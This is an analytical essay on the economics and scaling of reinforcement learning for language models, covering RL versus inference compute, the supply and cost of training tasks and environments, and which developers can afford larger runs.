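Most of the conclusion holds despite this uncertainty. At the recent growth rate of about fourfold a year, the largest training runs would need nearly seven years to grow 10,000 times, about eight to grow 50,000 times and ten to grow a millionfold. Even the smallest of these increases would take too long at that rate for developers to get a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 from RL compute alone within a few years. But estimates of the required increase range from 10,000 to 100 million times, which is too wide to support much more than that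 conclusion.

In a discussion with readers of his essay, Ord said that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute now brings less practical benefit than it did for the early GPT models, perhaps because developers have already trained on most books. One reader disagreed, arguing that GPT-4.5 used only about 10 to 15 times the compute of GPT-4 and so should not be expected to match the earlier jumps. If Ord is right, RL now needs less compute to match the benefit of 100 times the pretraining.

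### Longer attempts can halve the slope

The small amount of information in each attempt can't explain RL's shallow slope if the resulting inefficiency stays constant. When a reader raised this objection, Ord agreed and suggested that the growing length of attempts might explain the slope instead.

In DeepSeek's paper on R1, the length of attempts grew roughly linearly during RL, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows as the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If the score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in steps, it rises by b/2 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

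More generally, if the length of an attempt grows as the number of steps to the power k, the slope against compute is b/(k + 1). With k = 1, the slope for RL is halved, which matches the difference between RL and inference in the o1 charts. The calculation assumes that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* notes that accuracy rose roughly this way during R1's training. Ord warned that his estimate rested on some large assumptions, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how attempt lengths changed during o1's training.

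If this explanation is right, developers can partly control the slope by limiting the length of attempts. But a strict limit could also lower the ceiling, making a run more efficient at first and then stopping it from improving.

The reader who raised the objection also expected poor training data to account for part of the slope. Developers could increase RL compute cheaply at first, so they had less reason to spend on better tasks. As compute becomes more expensive, they should spend more on data, and returns to RL should recover. He guessed that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would take 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute (100^1.5 to 100²), compared with Ord's 1,000,000 times (100³). If RL compute grows fourfold a year, that takes five to seven years instead of ten. He gave no data for these exponents, so they are only a plausible alternative to Ord's estimate.

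Other readers pointed out that Ord's exchange rates hold RL methods fixed. Some improvements to those methods need almost no extra compute, such as the change in numerical precision that raised the ceiling in one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons. Ord reasonably counts such gains as research progress, separate from the effect of adding chips, but they mean that RL could keep improving models even if he is right about the returns to compute.

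### RL makes long reasoning useful

Ord's comparison of slopes treats RL and inference as two separate ways to raise a score, but a model without RL may not be able to use much more inference. In an earlier analysis, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. He estimated how much of the improvement would remain if the reasoning model used only as many tokens as the base model, and attributed the rest to longer reasoning.

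| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the reasoning model could make use of about 30 times as many tokens. RL taught the model to use those tokens, so it is a little misleading to call the last column the share due to inference. A developer would not have got the gain without the RL, and would have got only the amount in the first column without the longer reasoning. No division of the credit between the two is therefore uniquely correct.

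One critic asked whether Ord would expect Grok 4 before RL to match the final model if it could reason for 100 times as long. The exchange rate suggests it should, since the critic put the difference in RL at 10,000 times or more. The critic thought the earlier model would stop improving long before that point, and that the main purpose of RL is to reach performance that no amount of inference could get from that model.

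RL compute can be traded for inference compute only over the range where more inference continues to help, and there is some evidence that this range is limited. In Jones's experiments, each trained Hex agent's performance followed an S-curve as it searched longer, so extra search eventually stopped helping. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, finds some reason to believe that new models can reach scores that earlier models would almost never have reached at any expenditure. METR's comparison covers whole models, so better pretraining could explain some of the difference.

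Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning possible. His main point was that to benefit from most of the RL, a developer also has to pay for the longer reasoning each time someone uses the model. This is a weaker claim than saying RL has nearly stopped working, and Ord acknowledged in the discussion that the October essay's line about RL "nearing its effective limit" came across more strongly than he had intended.

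### Paying once or at every use

Developers pay for RL once but pay for inference whenever a customer uses the model, so RL can be the better purchase even at Ord's exchange rate. Let R be the cost of the RL so far and D the cost of running the model over its lifetime. Increasing RL tenfold costs another 9R. If this lets the model reach the same score with a third of the tokens, it saves two thirds of D, so the extra RL pays for itself if D is more than 13.5 times R.

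Suppose the score is the sum of one log-linear term for RL compute and another for inference compute, and a tenfold increase in inference compute adds twice as many points as a tenfold increase in RL compute. By the same reasoning as for pretraining and RL, the best split of the combined spending is one third on RL and two thirds on inference.

If both scaling laws are log-linear, the best split grows RL and inference compute by the same factor, so RL keeps its one-third share at every budget. This contradicts Ord's suggestion in the discussion that inference should grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as RL, which could make RL an ever smaller fraction of compute. The one-third figure leaves out RL's effect on how much inference a model can use, which would favour more RL.

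Customers also have to be willing to pay for longer reasoning. Ord noted that many consumers pay roughly a dollar a day for AI, and doubted that most would pay more than about ten. The Grok critic replied that longer reasoning will let models complete longer tasks, and that customers will pay more for those tasks.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising inference costs. Models may use more compute for the same task, relative to what a person would charge to do it, or they may be completing larger tasks. Ord's worry applies to the first case. The second needn't make models less economical, because a model that uses ten times as many tokens on a task that would take a person ten times as long still costs the same per hour of human work replaced.

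GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes inference at deployment from inference during training, in which a developer uses a lot of compute to generate good answers and then trains a model on them. Another reader similarly argued that long reasoning need not always require extra compute, because a developer could generate many long solutions, keep the correct ones, and train the next model to find them with fewer tokens. How much compute this would save has to be tested, and can't be determined by comparing o1 with o3.

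### Progress since October 2025

Broad measures of AI performance had not begun to level off by September 2026. They should have if the end of cheap RL scaling had stopped AI progress more generally. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale. One Epoch AI analysis, with data to December 2025, found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A later one, with data to the start of September 2026, found a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

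These figures weigh against a general stall, but Ord had not predicted one. He told readers he did expect progress to slow, but his main claim was that extra compute would contribute less to it. The index can't test that claim because it measures finished models, whose scores can rise because of more RL, better pretraining, improved methods or longer reasoning. If longer reasoning accounts for most of the increase, Ord would expect a steady rise.

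There has also been little time for the predicted slowdown to appear. Even a company that already spent equally on RL and pretraining could increase its RL compute about sevenfold in the first year. At the slope shown in o1's chart, that would add about 14 points on AIME. Most of the slowdown would come in later years, when RL compute could grow no faster than total compute.

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) thinks longer reasoning has probably helped speed up progress, but distinguishes two ways it can do so. Some models improve with more compute per task only up to the most they used in training. If such a model's RL training included attempts of up to 100,000 tokens, allowing it a million would not help further. Other models keep improving past the training limit, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. He believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 did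 not do this, and that developers have begun to master it only in the past year, perhaps just for some kinds of task.

To prevent a few unusually long attempts from setting the limit, Tillman defines it as the amount of compute per task, N, such that tasks using no more than N account for 99% of all training compute. He then describes extrapolation by its ceiling and slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the gain beyond N with the gain expected from continuing the earlier curve f:

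score at compute C = f(N) + p · (f(C) − f(N))

Suppose a model scores 50% at N and had been gaining 30 points from each tenfold increase in inference, as in the o1 chart. At ten times N, it would score 80% if p is 1, 65% if p is 0.5, and 50% if p is 0.

If p is 0, a developer that wants useful reasoning at ten times the length must also train on attempts that long, and each one takes at least ten times as much compute to generate. Scaling inference then requires scaling RL too, so Ord's comparison, which treats them as separate lines, understates the compute needed to scale inference. If p is close to 1, the developer can train on shorter attempts and let customers pay for longer ones when they need them. The RL compute then improves performance at lengths that never occurred in training, which a score measured at one fixed length would miss.

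Outsiders can't easily estimate p for commercial models, because developers don't publish how much training compute they used on each task. Tillman expects extrapolation to work best where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and cybersecurity, and to spread to other kinds of work as models get better at judging small differences in quality.

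## Whether training tasks must also grow exponentially

Every rollout needs a task and a scorer to judge the result. A developer that multiplies its RL compute by ten can collect ten times as many tasks, go over its existing tasks ten times as often, or make more attempts at each one. If only new tasks help, and people have to write them, a shortage of tasks could limit developers before a shortage of chips does.

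### Four meanings of "data"

In pretraining, researchers measure data with a single number, the count of tokens. In RL, "data" can mean at least four things:

- Distinct tasks, such as 50,000 different mathematics problems.
- Attempts per task, including those from repeated passes over the same problems.
- Distinct environments, the simulated apps, websites, code repositories or puzzles in which tasks take place. One environment can hold thousands of tasks.
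- Human expert hours, the time people spend writing tasks, worked solutions and marking schemes.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean increasing the number of attempts, tasks or environments, which makes their results hard to compare. Tan and colleagues fitted their data law to the number of distinct mathematics problems, but a model that saw more problems also trained for longer, so the law can't separate the effect of variety from that of extra training. One later study fitted separate laws for tasks, environments and attempts. Nobody appears to have published a law for expert hours.

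### How a task is used up

A task that the model nearly always solves gives GRPO almost nothing to learn from. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to sort lists and multiply numbers. A program generated the problems, so the supply was unlimited. The researchers tracked the share of problems on which the model's attempts received different scores.

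When the program drew only on the two easiest difficulty levels, the share of problems that gave a signal eventually fell to zero and learning stopped, even though every problem was new. When it drew on levels 0 to 100, the share stayed above zero but was low, because most problems were too hard. If only 20% of problems give a signal, a training run that fills its batches with useful problems has to attempt five problems for every one it keeps.

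To fix this, Zeng and colleagues started training at level 0 and raised the top level by one whenever the model got at least 90% of the hardest problems right. They also dropped the easiest levels as the model moved up, which kept the share of useful problems highest. On test problems from levels 0 to 20, this method did at least as well as training on exactly that range.

A developer therefore has to replace used-up tasks with harder ones, but doesn't necessarily need exponentially more of them. Suppose a model passes through ten levels of difficulty and needs 10,000 tasks at each. It needs 100,000 tasks in total, and that number grows linearly with the number of levels. The cost would grow exponentially if the price per task rose by a constant factor at each level. That is plausible where people write the tasks, since a problem that a strong model can't solve takes rarer expertise to write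 and check. It is less plausible where a program generates them, since a program that produces sorting problems, for example, can make the lists longer at almost no extra cost.

### Repeating the same problems

Developers can also reuse tasks that the model hasn't mastered yet. Tan and colleagues tested how far this works on models with 7 billion parameters. Every run processed the same total number of problems, but each problem appeared 1, 2, 5, 20, 25, 50 or 100 times depending on the run, so runs with more repetition used fewer different problems. All the runs had the same mix of difficulty and went from easy problems to hard ones.

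Repeating problems up to 25 times didn't significantly raise the final error on held-out problems. The first version of Tan and colleagues' paper reports moderate deterioration beyond 25 repeats, and at 100 the model clearly overfitted. If the run without repeats used the full set of about 50,000 problems, training on 2,000 problems 25 times each worked about as well as training on 50,000 once, but training on 500 problems 100 times each did not. One likely reason moderate repetition does little harm is that the model writes new attempts on every pass, so it never trains on quite the same text twice.

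They also found that more attempts per problem can partly make up for having fewer problems. Among group sizes from 4 to 32 attempts per problem, the largest gave the lowest error for a given number of distinct problems, but it also used the most compute.

Khatri and colleagues' longest run, on about 52,000 training problems, fits this result. At their standard 48 problems per step, its 7,400 steps would have made about 7 passes over the set. The run used far more compute per step than the standard one, so its batches may have been larger, but even 128 problems per step would have meant about 18 passes, still below 25. A set of that size can therefore support a very long run. But the score levelled off near 64.5%, and it's unclear from this run whether more problems would have raised that ceiling.

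Both experiments measured progress on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. They show that a developer can improve a model a lot with 50,000 mathematics problems, but they provide no evidence that those problems would teach it to prepare a tax return. For a new kind of work, the developer may need new tasks, no matter how many times the old ones can be usefully repeated.

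### What tasks and environments cost

The cost of new training material varies widely. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* measured the cost of several methods that use language models to generate it. Zeng and colleagues report that DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 hard mathematics problems, took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. SemiAnalysis, which researches the chip and AI industries, describes companies that hire developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash so AI agents can practise on the copies.

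| What the developer gets | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One generated attempt | $0.02 to $0.04 |
| One generated task | $0.15 to $0.21 |
| One generated environment | $3.80 to $4.10 |
| One problem in DeepMath-103K, with GPU-hours at $3.49 | $6 |
| One cloned website | $20,000 |

A developer pays for a cloned website once and can set many tasks in it, so a $20,000 site with 1,000 tasks costs $20 per task. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI has bought hundreds of these sites, which would cost between $2 million and $20 million in total at $20,000 each. More than 35 companies have started selling RL environments of various kinds.

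Estimates of total spending are much less certain. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. At $20,000 each, $1 billion would buy 50,000 websites. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year and says it appears to be the largest buyer of coding and computer-use environments. Anthropic has confirmed neither figure, and the second covers only part of the market. Kantrowitz reported in February 2026 that RL work had grown to more than half of Scale AI's training business, which also suggests that demand is rising but doesn't show how much is being spent.

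Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should spend heavily on each task, because a poor task wastes all the compute spent on it. The company assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per task in one training run. Reusing the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400.

Mechanize sells RL tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and its price per token may be too high for a developer running its own chips. At the rental price in *Athanor*, Reflection's run of 100 million attempts would cost about $0.24 per attempt. Making 64 attempts at a task in each of five runs would then cost $78, about a thirtieth of Mechanize's figure, though Reflection's attempts may have been shorter. Even $78 of compute could justify paying more than 20 cents for a task if the extra money made the task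 more useful, but it wouldn't justify paying thousands of dollars.

### Skills that need their own experts

Dwarkesh Patel worries more about how many kinds of task developers need. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argues that AI models have improved mostly because developers have given them more and better data, and that they have become only a little better at learning from each example. Companies that supply this data advertise for lawyers to write realistic securities filings, consultants to write exemplary market research, and people to turn old documents into polished Word files. Patel says each skill requires at least hundreds of experts to write example solutions and marking schemes and to explain their reasoning.

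Patel gives no source for the number of experts per skill. If it is roughly right, expert hours grow in proportion to the number of skills, which is expensive but not exponential. For exponential growth, each new skill would have to take a constant multiple, greater than one, of the hours the last one took, and he doesn't claim that. He also accepts that this kind of training can be worth the money, because many office tasks are common and a developer can spread the cost over billions of uses.

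In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel also argues that AIs can practise a skill only if it is "grindable" as well as easy to check, meaning that many attempts can run in parallel from the same starting point. He uses this to explain why AI agents have been slower to learn to use computers than to write code, even though a program can easily check whether an online order went through. A thousand coding agents can each work on an identical copy of a repository, but a thousand agents can't all try the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them.

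Cloned websites solve this problem, but building them takes a lot of labour. Patel expects AI models to get good enough at coding to build accurate clones themselves, after which computer use should improve quickly. He also mentions other reasons for the slow progress, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining, so we can't tell from this one area alone how much repeatability matters.

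The argument is stronger for starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result may take months or years, and nobody can restart with one decision changed. Plain GRPO learns nothing from a single attempt, because there are no other attempts to compare it with. More tasks of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Developers would have to rely on other learning methods, or on skills carrying over from tasks that agents can repeat.

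Patel calls it an open question whether skills will carry over that far. As a hint that they may not, he cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models may get worse on inputs longer than those in their training. Patel admits he may be reading too much into it.

### Tasks made by programs and models

For some skills, programs can generate the tasks, so people don't have to write each one. Zeng and colleagues built 400 environments by hand, including puzzles, competition programming problems and mathematical operations. Many use problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. To set an integration problem, for example, the program picks a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate, so the program never has to solve an integral itself.

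They tested the environments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. Training on the 400 environments raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, while continuing on the original problems added 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. So the model had little left to learn from its original problems, but RL on new ones could still improve it. The comparison changed both the variety of the problems and how their difficulty was controlled, so we can't tell which mattered more.

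In another test, the same environments improved a different model by about 2 points more than DeepMath-103K did over the same number of steps. DeepMath-103K consists of mathematics problems, while the benchmarks also covered coding and logic.

Building 400 environments still took a lot of expert work. Zeng and colleagues tried using leading language models to build them, but the models often wrote ambiguous questions, unreliable problem generators or checkers that couldn't handle unusual answers.

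*Agent-World* (2026) automated much more of the process and produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. For one type of task, a language model wrote a question, a program to solve it, and another program to check the answer. The developers kept the task only if an agent succeeded in at least two of five attempts. They then gave a strong commercial model ten attempts at each task they had kept, and it solved most of them in only one of the ten attempts. The developers take this as a sign that the tasks are difficult, but faulty questions or wrong answer keys would also lower the success rate.

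The developers then trained small models on 5,000 of these tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% on τ²-Bench, a test of tool use, and beat a much larger open model, Qwen3-235B. On MCP-Mark, a harder test, it scored 8.9%, compared with 53.1% for GPT-5.2. The generated environments don't account for all of the 8-billion-parameter model's performance, because the developers had fine-tuned it before RL on 40,000 worked examples from another of the company's models.

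*Agent-World* also creates new tasks after each round of RL. A second AI agent examines where the trained one failed, and a language model writes tasks aimed at those weaknesses. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) instead automatically makes existing environments harder, which lowered success in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Supervised fine-tuning on attempts from the harder environments also worked better than fine-tuning on attempts from the originals in all nine comparisons, though this is only indirect evidence about RL.

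### How much generated material is worth

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* compared nine ways of generating training material by mixing the output of each with real material. The researchers first used equal amounts of generated and real material to estimate how much of a real item one generated item was worth. They then kept the total fixed and increased the generated share until success fell 5% below the level with real material alone.

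| Method | What it mainly generates | Worth of one generated item | Generated items per real item when success falls 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | Environments | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| GenEnv | Environments | 0.66 | 8.1 |
| AutoPlay | Tasks | 0.54 | 3.1 |
| SWiRL | Attempts | 0.34 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | Attempts | 0.31 | 1.2 |

GenEnv develops an environment simulator alongside the agent and keeps the difficulty close to the agent's level. It did much better than the self-play method, which generates more experience from the model's own play. The researchers attribute this to the programming-language interpreter, which checks a generated environment every time it runs, whereas nothing outside the model corrects habits in its own attempts.

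A pool of 90% generated environments thus did nearly as well as an entirely real pool of the same size. If that ratio holds at larger scales, generation can expand a supply of real environments about tenfold. To grow the pool further without losing quality, a developer would need more real environments or a better generator.

### Does practice carry over?

If training on some tasks improves performance on very different ones, developers don't need separate training material for every skill. Zeng and colleagues trained each of four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, using the same training setup, and tested them on 50 environments left out of training. Every model did better when trained on more environments. A single environment can already generate endless problems, so more problems of the same kind would not have been enough to produce these gains.

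*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found something similar for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on 20,000 generated coding problems in four environments gave better results on mathematics and a higher pass@10 on coding than training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems.

Other results are less encouraging. When Tan and colleagues trained models on mathematics alone, performance improved on other mathematics tests but barely changed on coding and science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A manager at Scale AI told Kantrowitz that there is proof of some generalisation from RL, but also "fundamental limitations", and that AI companies' models are diverging as each company focuses on different kinds of work.

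Adding environments can even lower performance. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, used 200 environments in which models interpret images. With total compute fixed, performance did not rise steadily as they added more types of environment, and sometimes fell. To find out why, they made text versions of a set of environments and compared training one model on all of them with training a separate model on each. Joint training lowered the average score slightly with text, from 70.4 to 69.5, but more with images, from 48.4 to 43.2.

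In the image versions, the updates for different environments more often pulled the model's parameters in opposite directions. Zhu and colleagues also chose 30 of the 200 environments to cover a broad range of skills with little conflict, and training on this subset could beat training on the full pool. These results show that the number of environments alone is a poor guide to how useful a collection is. They don't contradict the results of Zeng and colleagues, whose environments are all text problems.

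### Laws for tasks and environments

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (June 2026) still listed scaling laws for environments as future research. Earlier experiments on the number of environments had too few data points to fit a scaling law. *EnvFactory* (2026), for instance, compared 50, 75 and 85 environments and reported diminishing returns because the second increase brought a smaller gain than the first. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would be expected to be smaller even without diminishing returns.

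*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2026, did fit such laws. The researchers changed one quantity at a time over a 32-fold range and measured the loss, L = −log(success rate), on held-out tasks. When they varied tasks or environments, they kept the number of attempts and updates the same, so the effect came from variety and not from extra training. For each quantity D, they fitted

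L = K·D^(−α) + L∞

This is the same kind of power law as in pretraining, with D in place of compute and K as a fitted constant. Halving the removable loss, L − L∞, therefore requires multiplying D by 2^(1/α).

| What grows | α | Multiple needed to halve the removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate worlds, such as another app, site or repository | 0.44 | 5 |
| Variations in tools or rules within a world | 0.28 | 12 |
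| Tasks | 0.26 | 14 |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | about 550 |
| New content only, with the same tools and rules | 0.07 | about 20,000 |

The exponents for tasks and attempts come from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics and coding in a single world. In that world, variations in tools and rules had an exponent of 0.41. Across 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject, environments always had the largest exponent, followed by tasks and then attempts. The researchers claim only this order, not the exact values.

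Under this law, the number of tasks does grow exponentially with the number of halvings of the loss. If L∞ were zero, halving the loss would raise a success rate of 50% to 71% and take 14 times as many tasks. Halving it again would raise the success rate to 84% and take about 200 times the original number of tasks, well beyond the 32-fold range that the researchers tested.

Adding tasks also brought almost no improvement when there were few environments. In a separate test on software repair, spreading 64 environments over eight repositories instead of one raised success on unfamiliar repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%.

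The result for tasks seems to conflict with that of Tan and colleagues, who cut the number of distinct problems by a factor of 25 with little harm to performance. With an α of 0.26, that cut should have multiplied the removable loss by 2.3. Different amounts of repetition may explain part of the conflict. The agent study used 256,000 pairings of a task with an environment. At its reference setting of 10,240 tasks, each task appeared in 25 pairings, and with a tenth as many tasks, each would appear in 250. That is well past the point where Tan and colleagues saw overfitting, although the pairings were not exact repeats.

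If compute grows exponentially, the number of training tasks does too, but much more slowly. In the best allocations the researchers found, ten times the compute came with about 1.9 times as many tasks, 2.2 times as many environments, 1.3 times as many attempts per task and a model 1.8 times as large. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in compute would need only about 3.5 times as many tasks.

These growth rates are better supported by the training runs than by the paper's derivation. The cost formula adds up separate costs for tasks, environments, attempts and model size. With fixed prices, a budget can only grow tenfold if at least one of these items grows tenfold or more, and at these rates none does. The predicted allocation beat the alternatives in the one larger test, so it may be a good way to divide a budget over that range, but that result is weak evidence for a hundredfold extrapolation.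 The largest budget was only about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of what R1-Zero's RL used.

Even at that scale, the generator could produce only 384 different combinations of tools and rules, while the recipe for the largest run required 500 environments. The researchers created the rest by placing existing combinations in new worlds.

They calculate that new worlds are the best use of money as long as each costs less than about $40, but a cloned website costs 500 times that. However, their largest compute budget would cost only about $150 at roughly $2 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, a price based on Epoch AI's figures for DeepSeek-V3. A developer that spends millions on a single RL run could afford to pay far more for each world.

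## Whether only a few companies can afford the next step

Compute, tasks and experiments all add to the price of the next improvement from RL. The argument that only a few companies will be able to pay it has four premises:

1. The next worthwhile gain takes about ten times as much RL compute as the last one.
2. RL already accounts for a large part of the cost of training a model, so ten times the RL means several times the total cost.
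3. Only a few companies can pay that much.
4. No cheaper route leads to the same level of performance.

### How big the next step is

A reasonable guess is that the next step will take ten times as much RL compute. No scaling law requires that figure, which mostly reflects what companies have done, since OpenAI and xAI both reported tenfold increases. On OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, each tenfold increase in RL compute added about 16 points on a mathematics competition, but returns within a single run can be much better or much worse. Once a run nears its performance ceiling, the developer has to pay for a better recipe, base model or set of tasks, and the run's scaling curve can't be used to estimate what those will cost.

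The next step in RL would cost some companies far more than others, because some already spend heavily on it and others don't. In a January 2025 essay that Epoch AI quotes, Dario Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. By July, xAI's chart showed as much compute for Grok 4's RL as for its pretraining. But Xiaomi spent only $2.6 million on RL for its Pro model in 2026, so ten times that would be $26 million.

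### Pricing the scale-ups

Chip rental prices rose during 2026. IntuitionLabs, which compares cloud providers, found that Lambda and Runpod listed Nvidia's H100 chip at $3.99 an hour in October, while Amazon charged $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time. Runpod had charged $3.29 in August. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.60 in November for chips released from 2020 to 2023, but some of these are slower than the H100.

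| GPU-hours | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Cost at $1.60 | Cost at $3.99 | Cost at $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 46 | $0.16 million | $0.4 million | $0.6 million |
| 1 million | 463 | $1.6 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| 10 million | 4,630 | $16 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| 100 million | 46,300 | $160 million | $400 million | $600 million |

R1-Zero's RL run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and Reflection's took about 7 million, or $28 million at $3.99 per GPU-hour. Grok 4's total is less certain, but xAI's chart, taken literally, implies about 10²⁶ FLOP of RL or more. At the same price, that would take about 94 million GPU-hours and cost roughly $0.4 billion if the chips averaged 30% of their top speed, or 280 million GPU-hours and $1.1 billion if they averaged 10%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 5%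 to 20% for RL in its main text and 1% to 10% in its appendix, because generation uses chips less efficiently. xAI used its own cluster, so its real cost may have been lower.

Ten times the compute in the last row is a billion GPU-hours, which would cost about $4 billion at $3.99 per GPU-hour. Going well beyond Grok 4's RL would cost a company about that much or more.

Developers that can pay these prices may still be unable to get chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes clusters as hard to rent in 2026. Large customers sign contracts years ahead, so a shortage hurts smaller developers more, even when both could pay the listed price.

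### Experiments, failed runs and staff

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on compute for research and development (R&D). The rest goes to experiments, generated training data, failed jobs and models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu estimated the final run's share for three companies. They used reported R&D spending for OpenAI and the figures that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models that each company released about a quarter later.

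| Company | Compute for R&D | Share for final runs | R&D spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The margins of error are wide. MiniMax also makes video models, and excluding those models' final runs while still counting their research costs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%.

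If these ratios apply to RL, a research programme with a $40 million run would cost $180 million to $420 million, and one with a $400 million run would cost $1.8 billion to $4.2 billion. A single scale-up would probably raise the programme's cost by less than this tenfold increase. Developers can test recipes on small runs and use the results for several models, so a final run ten times as large need not require ten times as many experiments. If half of OpenAI's spending on final runs in 2024 had gone to RL, ten times as much RL would have multiplied the cost of those runs by 5.5, but added only 43% to the R&D compute budget if the experiments had stayed the same size.

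These figures exclude other costs. In an older cost model of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI found that hardware made up 47% to 67% of development cost, so everything else added at least about half as much again. RL environments can also be expensive. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on them, about 2.5 times the $399 million that a 100-million-GPU-hour run would cost at $3.99 per GPU-hour.

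### Who can pay

OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use of its models. We can compare these budgets with the cost of single runs, priced at $3.99 per GPU-hour.

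| Developer and period | R&D compute | Share taken by a $40 million run | Share taken by a $400 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $9 billion | 0.4% | 4% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $5.9 billion | 0.7% | 7% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 19% | 185% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 28% | 284% |

Companies far smaller than OpenAI could therefore afford a $40 million run, although it would take up much of their budget. They could not afford a $400 million run, at least at the level they were spending before they sold shares to the public. Both companies may spend more now.

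Denain and Wu have no spending figures for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi or Mistral, but the compute used to train some of their models gives a rough idea of their spending. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴. At $2 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, the price used above for Xiaomi's pretraining, they would have cost about $8 million and $12 million. A $40 million RL run would cost more than three times as much as either model's whole training. Xiaomi has income from outside AI, so its low RL spending may reflect a choice more than a lack of money.

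A billion-GPU-hour run would take 463,000 H100 chips for 90 days, which is a serious undertaking even for the largest developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in H100s. The ranges are wide, especially for Google DeepMind and Meta, whose parent companies own many more chips than their AI laboratories use.

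| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100 chips | Share needed for a billion GPU-hours in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 29% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 39% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 46% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 75% |

These developers also need chips for customers and experiments, so few of them could have made such a run in 2025. But their computing capacity is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If about half of that goes to R&D, as in 2025, a $4 billion run would take 16% of the R&D compute budget.

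The largest technology companies have even more money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after first-quarter earnings. Most of this capacity serves cloud customers and other products, so the total is a poor measure of what they would spend on RL. But any of them could fund a $4 billion run with a small share of its budget if it expected the run to pay off.

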